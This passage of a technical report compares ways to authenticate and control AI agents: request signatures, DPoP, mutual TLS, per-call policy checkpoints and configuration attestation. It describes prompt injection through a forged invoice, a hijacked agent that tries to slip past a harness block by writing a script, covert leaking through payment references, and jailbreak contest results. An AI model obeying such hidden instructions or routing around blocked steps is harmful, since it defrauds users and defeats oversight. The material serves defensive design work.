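If the service looked up only the `keyid` in step 3, one agent could pose as another. Suppose the service already holds a key for `crook.example`. The crook signs a request with that key but puts the vendor's address in `Signature-Agent`. The service finds the key, verifies the signature, and attributes the request to the vendor without opening the vendor's directory.

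Web Bot Auth leaves authorisation to the site, so it does not include step 8, but without that step the scheme gives little protection against a token thief. The thief could set up a domain, publish his own key and sign a request that contains the stolen token, and every check up to step 7 would pass. To catch this, the service has to compare the signer with the agent named in the token's `act` field, and somebody has to maintain the list that connects the two names.

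If the directory is down and the service has no copy of the key, Meunier and Major recommend treating the request as "unverified" rather than "invalid". A service that already has a copy should keep using it during an outage, because otherwise a crashed web server would cut the agent off from every service. However, this means a key the vendor has removed keeps working wherever a cached copy remains. The draft's sample directory allows caching for a day, and the protocol has no faster way to revoke a key.

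### The draft's status and the agent card

Web Bot Auth is not a standard yet. The revision history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. It also shows that the September version, by Meunier and Major, had not yet gone to the steering group that approves standards, a step that the charter in the IESG's *WG Action* (2025) had scheduled for April. The charter also limits the work to websites meant for humans and excludes programming interfaces such as the payment service's. The invoice agent would be within scope when it downloads a bill from a supplier's customer portal. RFC 9421 works for any HTTP request, so the payment service could adopt the same format, but it shouldn't expect the group to design for payments.

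Part of the delay comes from disagreement about whether the web needs this at all. According to the IETF (2025) minutes of the group's November meeting, the chairs skipped the detailed proposals and returned to discussing the problem. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a *Consumer Reports* bot that checks the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing and focus on sites' real complaint, bots that generate too much traffic. By July 2026, the IETF (2026) agenda gave 40 minutes each to his proposal for anonymous bot authentication and the signature draft.

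Jonathan Hoyland objected at the November meeting that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address. The September draft addresses much of this by making the signature cover the `Signature-Agent` entry. An attacker can still copy a vendor's key into their own directory, but they can't change the address in the vendor's signed requests or sign new ones.

The directory contains keys but no information about the agent's purpose. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a second file, the signature agent card, to describe the agent. The card can give the agent's name, a contact address, the purpose of its visits, how many requests to expect, whether a user triggers them, and whether the agent obeys robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. It uses the same format as the documents that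 describe OAuth clients, so an existing OAuth client document is already a valid card. A registry could list many cards or key directories so that a site doesn't have to collect them one by one.

A site operator could use the card to contact the vendor when the invoice agent misbehaves, or to notice when the agent sends a thousand requests a second instead of the expected ten. But the vendor writes the card, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid sites from treating its contents as verified behaviour. The card specification is still an individual draft, and its October version and the September protocol draft differ on how a request should point to a card.

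### DPoP: tying the token to a key

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9449, builds step 8 into the token. When the harness requests an access token, it also sends the authorization server a small signed document containing its public key. The server computes the key's thumbprint, as for a `keyid`, and writes it into the token as `"cnf": {"jkt": "poqk…8r0U"}`. The server's signature on the token covers the thumbprint, so nobody can replace it.

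For each request, the harness then signs a new document, the DPoP proof, and sends it in a header next to the token. The proof contains the public key and these fields:

```
{"jti": "e1J9…", "htm": "POST",
 "htu": "https://api.payments.example/payments",
 "iat": 1796133600, "ath": "fUHy…"}
```

The payment service verifies the proof with the key inside it, then hashes that key and checks that the result matches `jkt` in the token. The second check stops a thief who signs a proof with a different key. The service needs no key directory, because it already trusts the authorization server. It also checks that `htm` and `htu` match the method and address of the request, that `ath` is the hash of the token, that `iat` (the time of signing) is recent, and that it hasn't seen `jti` (the proof's unique identifier) before.

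A service can also require a nonce that it issues itself. It rejects the first request and returns a nonce, which the harness includes in the next proof. This helps against an attacker who controls the harness for a few minutes and has it sign proofs with future dates, because those proofs can't include a nonce that the service hasn't issued yet. The nonce shows that a proof is recent, but the harness may use the same nonce for several requests, so the service still needs `jti` to detect a reused proof.

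The proof doesn't cover the request body. Suppose an attacker controls a gateway that decrypts traffic between the vendor and the payment service. He holds back the agent's request, changes `supplier-12` to his own account and €1,840 to €18,400, and forwards it with the original token and proof. Every DPoP check passes, because the method and address still match, the proof is seconds old, and the service hasn't seen its `jti`, since the original request never arrived. The proof also leaves out the query string, the part of an address after the question mark, so he could change a search or a filter there.

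This gap is wider for agents than for ordinary web programs. A Model Context Protocol client sends all its tool calls to a server as POST requests to one address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. The proof for "list unpaid invoices" therefore has the same `htm` and `htu` as the proof for "create payment". An intermediary could replace one tool call with the other, limited only by the token's permissions.

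DPoP proofs leave out the request body to keep the scheme simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. RFC 9449 allows extra fields in the proof, so two parties could agree to add a hash of the body. The agent could also send its DPoP-bound token with an HTTP message signature that covers `Content-Digest`.

### Mutual TLS: signing the connection

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server presents a certificate when a connection opens. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and signs a hash of the opening messages, which include fresh random values from both sides. A recorded signature can't be reused, because the next connection has different random values. The two sides also derive keys from the exchange that encrypt everything that follows, including request bodies. The harness signs only once per connection, and each request relies on that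 signature.

RFC 8705, from 2020, connects this to OAuth. The authorization server puts a hash of the harness's certificate into the access token, and the payment service compares it with the hash of the certificate used on the current connection. Someone who steals the token can connect with their own certificate, but its hash won't match the one in the token.

Brian Campbell, who helped write both RFC 8705 and DPoP, suggested mutual TLS to the Web Bot Auth group as a better and less costly approach, according to the IETF minutes. His suggestion makes sense where one company runs both ends of the connection, because the software is mature and the application needs no signing code.

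Gateways are the main difficulty. Backman and colleagues explain that TLS protects a single connection, but a request may cross several. If the payment service sits behind a gateway, the agent's connection ends there, and the service receives only a connection from the gateway. The gateway can copy the agent's certificate into a header, but the service then has to trust the gateway. The gateway must also delete any such header that arrives from outside, because certificates are public and a thief could otherwise put the agent's certificate in the header.

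Short-lived certificates also make the harness request new tokens more often. SPIRE gives the harness a new certificate about every half hour, and a token that contains the old certificate's hash stops working on connections that use the new one. With DPoP, the harness can keep the same key for as long as the token lasts.

### Comparing the three

| | HTTP message signature | DPoP | Mutual TLS with a bound token |
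|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent signs | The parts of the request it lists, including the body if it adds a hash | Method, address without the query string, time and token hash | The opening messages of the connection |
| Protection against replay | Expiry time; the service may also require a nonce | Time of signing and `jti`; the service may also require its own nonce | New random values for every connection |
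| Behind a proxy | Still verifies if the proxy leaves the covered parts alone | Still verifies if the service knows its public address; the proxy can change the body | Ends at the proxy, which must vouch for the certificate |
| What the service must keep | Public keys by directory address, and recent nonces | The authorization server's key, and recent `jti` values | Trusted issuers or known certificates, and the open connections |

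For the invoice agent, a DPoP-bound token plus a message signature over the body looks like the best combination if there are gateways between the agent and the service it calls. Each payment then needs two signatures, which adds little overhead at the rate companies pay bills. A crawler that fetches millions of pages might reasonably use only the Web Bot Auth minimum.

### A replay within one minute

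If the payment service checks only times, an attacker can reuse the signed payment of €1,840. The harness signs it at 14:00:00, and the service pays supplier 12 a moment later. An attacker who can read the gateway's log copies the whole request and sends it again at 14:00:20. The signature is genuine and has 40 seconds left, so the service pays a second time. At ten copies a second, he could trigger 400 more payments, totalling €736,000, before the signature expires at 14:01:00. The money would all go to supplier 12, so the attack is useful to him only if he has an arrangement with the supplier or just wants to cause damage.

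Now the service also records nonces. The first request puts `q7Rk…` on the list, and the service rejects the copy at 14:00:20 because that nonce is already listed. The attacker can't substitute a new nonce without invalidating the signature. After 14:01:00 the service can delete the entry, because the expiry check will reject any later copy. If the service tolerates clocks that are five seconds off, it has to keep the entry five seconds longer.

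How much of the request the signature covers matters as much as the nonce:

| Signature covers | Service checks | Copy sent at 14:00:20 | Gateway alters the original before it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host only | Times | Works, even with a new payee | Works |
| Host only | Times and nonce | Fails | Works |
| Method, host, path, token and body hash | Times | Works, but only repeats the same payment | Fails |
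| Method, host, path, token and body hash | Times and nonce | Fails | Fails |

All of a service's servers must share one list of nonces. If two servers keep separate lists, the attacker can send his copy of the request to the server that didn't handle the original. Looking up a nonce and recording it must also be one indivisible operation, or two copies that arrive together could both pass. At 1,000 requests a second, a service with a one-minute window has to remember about 60,000 nonces. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum lifetime of 24 hours, which would increase the list to 86.4 million. They let each service decide whether to require nonces.

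Nonces don't prevent duplicate payments from honest retries. If the payment succeeds but the reply gets lost, the harness may sign the request again with a new nonce and pay supplier 12 twice. Payment services commonly prevent this by requiring a unique reference for each payment and refusing to process the same reference twice. If the reference is in the signed body, it also stops the attacker's copies, and it keeps working after the service has deleted the nonce.

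### What a valid signature leaves unproved

Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent, whether it is benign or whether it is allowed to do what it requests. Their protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents. A dishonest operator whom sites have blocked can switch to a new address by buying another domain name. A firewall that acts on these signatures therefore still needs rules for agents it doesn't recognise and for known agents whose behaviour changes.

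At the November meeting, Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity or only use it as a proxy for its behaviour. According to the IETF minutes, she thought it was a poor proxy. For the invoice agent she is probably right. If the agent were hijacked after a year of honest payments, a fraudulent payment from it would still verify. An identity lets the payment service look up the agent's record and stop that agent without blocking others, but only after someone has noticed the fraud.

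The signature also does not identify the program that made it. If a developer at the vendor copied the private key into a debugging script, the script's requests would verify just like the harness's.

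## Checking the agent at tools, endpoints and firewalls

A signature has an effect only if some program, called a checkpoint, refuses requests that lack a valid one. The checkpoint has to run outside the model, because a hijacker can get a model to ignore a rule that exists only in its prompt. The invoice agent's €1,840 payment may pass through four checkpoints: the harness, the firewall around the vendor's server, the firewall in front of the payment company's site, and the payment service itself.

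### What each checkpoint can see

| Checkpoint | Usually run by | Can read | Cannot read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The agent's vendor | The task, the tool's name and its arguments, before encryption | Connections that a script opens on its own |
| Outbound firewall around the agent | The vendor or its cloud provider | Destination, timing and amount of data for each connection routed through it | Tool names and arguments inside encrypted traffic |
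| Web firewall in front of a site | A network company that the site hires | The decrypted request and its signature | What the agent read beforehand, or why it is calling |
| Tool server | The relying service | The decrypted request, the token and its own records | What the agent did with other tools |

Encryption hides the most from the outbound firewall. "List unpaid invoices" and "create payment" can both travel to the same address as a few hundred unreadable bytes. Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model* that a network control can enforce a method or a recipient only if the protocol exposes it or the traffic ends at a trusted point that decrypts it. The vendor could set up such a point, but every token would pass through it, and mutual TLS between the harness and the payment service would no longer run end to end.

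The harness can read every argument in the calls that go through it, but if the agent has a tool for running scripts, a script can try to connect to the internet directly. It therefore makes sense to use a firewall as well. If the harness has a bug, the firewall still limits the agent to a list of permitted destinations, and a mistake in that list doesn't give the agent any new tools.

The payment service can't rely on either of them, because a dishonest host could switch both off. It has to repeat the checks it depends on, and it has records that nobody else has, such as this morning's change to supplier 12's bank details. Silverlock points out that the Model Context Protocol's authorization layer sets no policy for individual tools or arguments, so the harness or the tool server has to.

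### The Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, which runs a large network in front of other companies' websites, published Silverlock's model in August 2026. The model is a reference architecture, so it specifies what each part must guarantee but not the message format. The checkpoints test every action against the agent's identity, its task and the protected data the task has already touched, and permission for one action never carries over to the next.

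An administrator writes a template once for each kind of task. When a task starts, a component called the task-scoped access engine works out the most that this run may ever do:

C₀ = template ∩ principal's authority ∩ agent's authority ∩ resource owner's policy

The symbol ∩ means the permissions that appear in every set. If the template allows payments up to €5,000 but Maria may approve only up to €2,000, the ceiling for her run is €2,000. The identity broker then exchanges the agent's general identity for a credential that covers only this task, expires no later than the task, and is tied to a key in the harness. The mediation layer (the harness and the outbound network control) refuses anything outside the ceiling.

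The unusual part is what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. Once the agent has read protected data, its permissions can shrink but never grow, so that C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ and so on until the task ends. This is mainly a defence against data theft. An agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can copy out a table before alarms tuned to human speed go off. The policy states in advance which events trigger the ratchet and which permissions each event removes. A transition works like this:

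1. The harness receives the protected data and keeps it from the model.
2. A shared store records the new, narrower state. It accepts one change at a time, so parallel tool calls can't overwrite each other's restrictions.
3. The harness cancels or finishes work that began under the old state, and the network control closes or rechecks open connections.
4. Every enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new state.
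5. The harness releases the data to the model.

If the harness released the data first, a sub-agent working in parallel could send it out before the firewall restrictions took effect. Not even a human approver can lift the restrictions on a running task. Work that needs a removed permission has to start as a new task in a fresh environment. Protected data that enters the new task keeps its restrictions unless an authorized person declassifies it.

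All of this depends on accurate labels. If nobody marked the invoices as protected, reading them does not restrict the agent. Labels that are too broad make the ratchet block legitimate work, which Silverlock expects to happen while policies are still coarse. He gives no measurements of how often it does. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in an architecture that routes agents' traffic through a programmable network.

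### A read, a refused payment and a blocked connection

Suppose the invoice agent starts its weekly run under this model at 14:00. For ten minutes it may read approved invoices, pay up to €2,000 to each supplier on an approved list, and open support tickets with the payment company.

The model's first call requests the invoices that are due. The harness checks that the call is within the ceiling and sends it to the database with the task's credential. The database returns 14 invoices, which the policy classes as protected because they contain bank details. The harness passes them to the model only after the ratchet has removed support tickets from the agent's permissions. The agent can still pay approved suppliers.

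One of the invoices contains hidden text from the hijacker, claiming that supplier 12 has a new bank account and is owed €18,400. The model returns a call to pay that account. The access engine refuses the call because the account isn't on the list of allowed payees and the amount exceeds the ceiling. The model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and may try again with a smaller amount, but the engine will refuse again because the account still isn't on the list.

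The hidden text also contains an instruction to put the full invoice list in a support ticket, "for audit". The agent could have opened a ticket at 14:00, but the harness now blocks it. The model then writes a script that sends the list straight to the support system's address, and the harness allows the script because running scripts is one of the agent's ordinary tools. The outbound firewall drops the connection because the ratchet has also removed that address from the firewall's allowlist.

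Silverlock's own example is a nightly agent that compares two ledgers and posts a summary to a finance channel. Its output is also tightly controlled. Trusted software checks and stores the result, which may contain only a status and some totals, and the model receives an identifier that it can post to one fixed channel. The invoice agent's output is harder to control because bank transfers usually carry a free-text reference that the payee can read. A dishonest supplier could have the agent leak competitors' prices a few words at a time in the references of genuine payments. To prevent this, the payment tool should build the reference from the invoice number instead of accepting text from the model.

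### Approving and executing the same request

A checkpoint is useless if it approves one request and a different one goes out. Suppose the model returns a payment request with the field `amount` twice, first as 1840.00 and then as 18400.00. Programs differ in how they read repeated fields, so the checkpoint might use the first value and the payment service the second. Or the request might be to "pay the supplier's current account", and the account might change just after the checkpoint looks it up.

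In Silverlock's design, an adapter fills in everything that matters in the request, including the operation, the recipient, the customer and any argument that affects the scope, and then freezes the request. The access engine evaluates this frozen version, and the adapter executes the same version. DPoP alone can't extend this guarantee to the payment service, so the harness should also sign a hash of the approved body.

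### Refusing when the check fails

Checkpoints can fail, for example when the policy service crashes or the firewall doesn't confirm a new state in time. Silverlock requires the controls to "fail closed", meaning that any error, conflict or missing confirmation blocks the action. Otherwise an attacker who can't get past the checkpoint could overload it and wait for the agent to continue unchecked.

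The drawback is that an outage also stops legitimate payments. Stopping all payments is still usually the right choice for the invoice agent, because the customer can pay a bill a day late but may never recover a fraudulent transfer. A different choice could be reasonable for a system that only looks up public exchange rates.

Settings that turn a control off deserve as much attention as crashes. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) specifies a checkpoint that denies calls when its authorization service is down, but operators may let calls through instead during development or migration, and the log records this. The server in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) normally requires a certificate stating the agent's intent, and refuses a tool call if the certificate has expired or doesn't match the call and its estimated effect. In "legacy" or "off" mode, it skips the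 certificate and applies only the older, static permissions. Such modes make it easier to introduce a control gradually, but somebody has to remember to end them.

### Fixed rules before each tool call

Silverlock's access engine applies fixed rules, and several other designs from 2026 do the same for individual tool calls. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), the model proposes an action from a finite list, a checker that contains no language model decides whether to allow it, and a trusted adapter carries out the approved action. The paper's theorem is that no output from the model can make a refused action run, provided the checker is correct and every call goes through it. The theorem covers only authorisation, so the model may still choose badly among the allowed actions.

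Uchibeke's version is the Open Agent Passport, a signed document that lists an agent's capabilities and limits. A hook in the harness runs before every tool call, verifies the passport and checks the call against the rules for that kind of action. If an agent has a limit of $100 per transaction and tries to charge $500, the hook blocks the call. A sandbox that only restricts which hosts the agent can reach would let the charge through.

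Uchibeke tested this in a public contest in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under the strictest one, leaving a $5,000 prize unclaimed. But Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as having zero capabilities and a limit of $0, so it would block legitimate transfers too. The result is decent evidence that an attacker can't get around the hook by persuading the model. It is much weaker evidence about a realistic policy, which has to allow some payments. Participants also chose their own difficulty level, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

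The speed measurements are more directly useful. A decision took a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's cloud service, excluding the client's network round trip. A local check took 174 milliseconds because it started a separate Python process each time. Either delay is acceptable for paying invoices.

Rules that look at one call at a time can miss a large payment split into smaller ones, which is a well-known weakness. The hijacker who couldn't get €18,400 in one payment might ask for ten payments of €1,840 to an approved supplier who is in on the fraud. Uchibeke acknowledges this and plans to add running totals in the next version.

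*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) uses an agent's history to decide whether to approve, escalate or refuse each request. In a test with 500 financial requests that were each valid individually, a checker with no record of earlier requests approved all 500. The protocol, which used the same scoring but also kept a record of earlier requests, approved only two automatically, began escalating after three actions and began refusing after eleven. The median decision took under a microsecond with the history in local memory. Access to the history is the bottleneck, and an artificial delay of 5 milliseconds in the history store cut throughput from 920,000 requests a second to 470.

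A company that pays 30 genuine bills every Friday also produces a run of individually valid requests, so somebody has to tune these thresholds for each task. Fernandez found that an earlier version could refuse valuable actions because the same agent had taken many harmless ones elsewhere. The newer version counts each combination of agent, capability and resource separately. An attacker who knows the scoring formula can still keep every request within policy and avoid triggering the controls.

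None of these rules would catch a forged invoice from supplier 12 for a normal amount, because nothing in the tool call shows whether the goods arrived. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that the agent have no authority of its own to carry out high-risk actions. The agent first declares the intended action and receives a random identifier. It then collects signed statements from independent systems. Each statement contains that identifier and an expiry time, and a central hub checks the statements before allowing the action.

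For the invoice agent, the warehouse system might sign a statement that the delivery arrived, and a bank might sign one that the account belongs to the supplier. The agent can carry these statements but can't forge them or reuse them for another payment. A statement can still be wrong if the system that signed it is wrong, and the facts may change between the check and the payment, so the statements have to expire quickly. Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept but reports no measurements. Several extra queries per payment seem worthwhile for large transfers, but less so for a €12 subscription.

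### Google's Beyond Zero

Google also wants to authorise individual actions, but gives AI a larger part in the decision. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) combines a "floor" of fixed rules with a reasoning engine that takes into account the user's job, current assignments and recent behaviour, as well as the sensitivity of the data. AI systems do much of this reasoning in advance by turning personnel records, project data and documents into simple attributes, which a fast check can use when a request arrives. A slower analysis looks for patterns across many actions.

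Their example is an internal agent called SalesGenie, which is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document. The agent and its user both have valid certificates, so an application-level check would let the request through. Beyond Zero's engine finds that the user works on sales accounts in one region, and that normally only the strategy and finance teams open this document. The user has to confirm that she intended the access and then get approval from the team that owns the data. If she can't, and further analysis finds signs of data theft, the system cuts off some or all of her access. Valente and Zalewski expect this to happen without human review in the vast majority of cases.

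This approach is more flexible than the Agent Access Model. An unusual but legitimate request can go ahead after a challenge, whereas the ratchet would require a new task. But the flexibility also gives an attacker more ways to influence the decision, because the engine may use logs of the agent's prompts and plans, which can contain the attacker's text. Silverlock warns that attackers can shape inferred intent in this way, though he regards the two approaches as compatible. His model limits what the agent can do, and a reasoning engine can evaluate the actions that are still allowed. That seems right for payments, where the list of payees should stay fixed however convincing the agent's explanation is.

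*Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that early internal deployments of Beyond Zero improved the detection of access abuse at Google, but it gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how well the system works. The missing false-alarm rate matters a lot because the system can lock out employees automatically.

### Signed and unsigned agents at the web firewall

A public website can't require a task credential from every visitor, because most visitors have no prior relationship with it. Its firewall has to rely on partial evidence. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists the usual signals, including the IP address, details of the encrypted connection and whatever the client reports about itself. A firewall might block an address that sends ten times as many requests as others, or allow it more requests if the connection appears to be shared.

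A signature gives sites an additional, more reliable way to recognise agents that want to be recognised. Cloudflare reports that OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud division sign requests from their platforms. If the invoice agent signs its request to download a bill from a supplier's portal, the portal's firewall can verify the signature and then apply the supplier's rule for that agent, such as allowing 60 downloads an hour.

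Cloudflare's customers can also set rules for a whole category of "signed agents", separate from crawlers that companies run for themselves. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first members, chosen because end customers control the remote browsers. Signed agents can still be scored as bots. Cloudflare's own browser service signs its requests but always receives a bot score of 1, which means certainly automated on the company's scale from 1 to 99. A site that blocks all low scores could therefore block a legitimate signed agent unless it makes an exception.

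Unsigned requests are still the norm. Meunier and Major state that a site cannot infer anything about a visitor from a missing signature, not even whether it is a bot. A site that wants a signature can refuse the request with status code 403 and a header that lists what the agent should sign. If it has received the same signature too often, it can reply with code 429 and ask for a new one. Requests with unverified signatures should go through the site's existing bot controls.

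A site can also check one signature and then issue a session credential for later requests, which saves processing time. This credential brings back the risk of a thief copying a token, so Meunier and Major advise that it last no longer and allow no more than the original signature.

### The gatekeeper objection

The protocol lets each site decide which agents to admit, but many sites hire the same few companies to decide for them. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* objects that Cloudflare can unilaterally change its global block list of AI bots. A new crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners might be added to the list and lose access to much of the web. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts request signatures as the right long-term tool but objects to Cloudflare being both arbiter and gateway.

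Small and anonymous operators also worry that signing may become compulsory in practice. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, records the concern that sites might start to expect authentication from every bot, which would make it harder to introduce new ones and push the market towards a few large firms. Participants at an IETF meeting also argued that authentication would favour organisations that are already well resourced. Accessibility tools and personal agents could lose access too, even though they act for individual people.

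Nottingham also gives reasons in favour of signatures. Sites already block bots by IP address, which can shut out innocent users who share the address and gives them little recourse. A small operator that rents cloud servers loses its reputation whenever its address changes, but a signature would let it keep it. Some bots belong to companies more powerful than the sites they visit.

Meunier and Major answer part of the objection in the draft. Signing is voluntary, and the protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned visitors worse. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, so no central authority issues the identities. Cloudflare also wants anyone to be able to write a registry of agents' keys, so that site owners could choose among competing curators.

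Cloudflare, where Meunier works, goes further in its 2026 post, arguing that identity suits large crawlers, while people and the assistants that act for them should be able to prove good behaviour anonymously. It also argues that no single gatekeeper should control who takes part. Its proposed test is whether anyone in the world can build their own device or browser and still access the web. Cloudflare admits that a system for proving properties can come to require them, and that nobody fully knows yet how to build an open alternative. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* announces joint work with Cloudflare and other browser makers on limiting abusive bots while keeping the web anonymous by default.

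*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes the most developed anonymous design for bots, which builds on an architecture that Meunier co-wrote. An organisation called an anchor vets the bot's operator and issues a credential. The bot then gives the site a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the bot holds a valid credential from that anchor and reveals nothing else. The site can limit requests per bot but can't tell which of the anchor's customers is visiting or connect one visit to the next.

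This protects a price-comparison bot from a shop that would rather not serve it. However, the site can no longer allow or block particular bots or audit what they do, so the supplier's portal couldn't use the scheme to admit the invoice agent by name. The scheme also moves some of the gatekeeping to the anchors. Rescorla and Barnes think a bot should need only a few credentials to reach most sites, which is easiest if there are few anchors, and they suggest that a large content network could run its own anchor.

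The replies deal better with the protocol than with the market around it. A small vendor can publish a key in an afternoon and sign every request correctly. But if thousands of suppliers keep a default firewall setting that blocks unfamiliar agents, the vendor still has to persuade the company that chose the default to let its agent through.

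## Checking the agent's model, prompt and tools

A checkpoint can verify every signature on a payment request without detecting that the vendor has changed the agent, because the certificate doesn't cover the agent's configuration. For example, the vendor could move an invoice agent to a cheaper model, add a line to its prompt and install a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and the agent's requests would still verify.

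In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) calls the last of these changes "silent capability escalation". A hash of the harness may not reveal it, because a harness that discovers tools through the Model Context Protocol runs the same program before and after the change. The payment service needs a way to check which model, prompt and tools the agent is using now.

### Agent cards

A check could start with the card that an agent publishes under Google's A2A protocol. Other agents read this card when they decide which agent to give a job to. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in the version 1.0 card, eight of them compulsory. No field holds the model or a hash of the prompt. This omission follows from the protocol's design. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a caller never sees its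 model, tools, memory or plan.

The publisher can sign the card, though A2A doesn't require it. Software puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes, then signs those bytes. If the caller accepts only signatures made with the original publisher's key, this helps against an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the address where callers send work. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare stresses that the caller still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

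A correctly signed card can also be misleading. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two annotators judged 27 of them suspicious and one malicious. One card for a cryptocurrency agent included a claim that the agent "should be the top recommendation", aimed at any model that reads the card while choosing an agent.

The same paper tests language models as screeners. The best one, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of 600 cards that the researchers had doctored and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the 60 originals. On a separate set of 260 invented cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3%. But the annotators and the models saw only the text of each card, so a vendor that wrote an accurate card and later replaced the model would still pass.

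### Registering a configuration and comparing it

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a stricter procedure and have released software for it. The calling organisation registers what its agent should be running, and the agent's host reports what it is running with every request. For the invoice agent it would go like this:

1. The vendor approves a model, a list of tools and a system prompt, which is the standing text that the harness puts before every task.
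2. The vendor's certificate authority signs an identity token for the agent. The token contains the model's name, the tool list and a SHA-256 hash of the prompt.
3. When the agent makes a request, software on its host looks up the model, tools and prompt in use, and signs a report of them.
4. The harness sends the request together with the token and the report.
5. A proxy in front of the receiving service verifies both signatures and compares the report with the token. If anything differs, it refuses the request.

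Suppose an engineer at the vendor edits the prompt so that the agent may split large payments. The edit wouldn't change an agent card, but the new hash doesn't match the token, so the payment service refuses the agent's requests until the vendor's authority signs a new token. Someone who controls that authority must therefore approve the change.

However, the vendor decides what counts as approved. If it registers the weaker prompt, the comparison succeeds. The payment service could keep its own list of acceptable hashes, but it cannot tell from a hash what the prompt contains, so someone it trusts would have to read the prompt first. If the harness writes the current date into the system prompt, the hash also changes every day, so the vendor would have to hash only the fixed part.

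### Agent Trust Infrastructure

The comparison is one of five layers of checks in ATI, which Nguyen and Husain designed for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, called an AgentCA. An agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, and the AgentCA signs a certificate that links the identifier to an organisation and a role. There is no root authority above the AgentCAs. Organisations exchange their AgentCAs' public keys directly, and each AgentCA may certify only its own organisation's agents. An intruder who takes over an AgentCA can therefore create fake agents only within that organisation.

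The layers do the following:

- **Identity** checks that the key matching the agent's identifier signed the request.
- **Trust** checks that a recognised AgentCA issued the certificate for its own organisation, and that the certificate is neither expired nor revoked.
- **Attestation** compares the model, tools and prompt hash with the approved values.
- **Policy** applies three rules to database calls: no writes to another organisation's records, no processing of the same transaction twice, and no bulk reads from a sensitive office.
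- **Accountability** blocks nothing. It writes each allowed action to a signed log and flags one suspicious pattern for review.

To test this, Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations whose agents handle university work such as admissions and financial aid. The organisations used six agent frameworks, but the attacks ran in only two of those frameworks. The researchers tried 14 attacks, each in five wordings on five models with three repetitions, for a total of 75 trials per attack at each stage. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all weak by late-2026 standards. Five models voted on whether each attack had been stopped. Four of these judges were also among the models tested, although the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

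With no defence, 43% of attacks failed, mostly because the model refused. Nguyen and Husain then switched on the four blocking layers one after another, and the share of attacks that failed rose to 49% after Identity, 61% after Trust, 76% after Attestation and 84% after Policy.

| Attack | Layer aimed at it | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a key | Identity | 20% | 100% |
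| Certificate from an unrecognised authority | Trust | 53% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | Trust | 37% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | Trust | 54% | 100% |
| AgentCA vouching for another organisation | Trust | 75% | 100% |
| Replaced model | Attestation | 0% | 100% |
| Replaced tool | Attestation | 79% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | Attestation | 27% | 100% |
| Resubmitted transaction | Policy | 15% | 75% |
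| Unauthorised write to another organisation | Policy | 15% | 71% |
| Bulk export by an insider | Policy, in part | 96% | 81% |
| Agent told to extract another office's data | None | 44% | 67% |
| Instructions hidden in data | None | 51% | 52% |
| Private data combined from two offices | None; flagged in the log | 31% | 32% |

Each of the first three layers addresses different attacks. Identity alone stopped every outsider. Adding Trust raised the share of attacks stopped from 56% to 100% for unrecognised certificates, and from 37% to 93% for a compromised partner. In most of the remaining 7% of trials, no judge returned a verdict. Identity and Trust did not stop a replaced model, because the key and certificate were genuine. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job, so its behaviour did not reveal the replacement either. Adding Attestation stopped it in every trial.

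That jump from 0% to 100% confirms that identity checks miss a replaced model and that a comparison catches it. It doesn't measure how hard the comparison is to fool, because the simulated attacker didn't hide the replacement, and a program that compares two names will always detect when they differ.

The Policy results are less clear-cut, because a rule works only if the agent makes the call that the rule is written to match. Some models, for example, left the transaction number out of the database write, so the rule against repeats had nothing to match.

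Hidden instructions got through about half the time, with or without the defences. Two of the models never stopped them, while another stopped them in 93% of trials. Combining data from two offices looks the same as a legitimate task that needs both, so ATI only flags it. The fall from 96% to 81% for the insider has no clear cause, and Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise.

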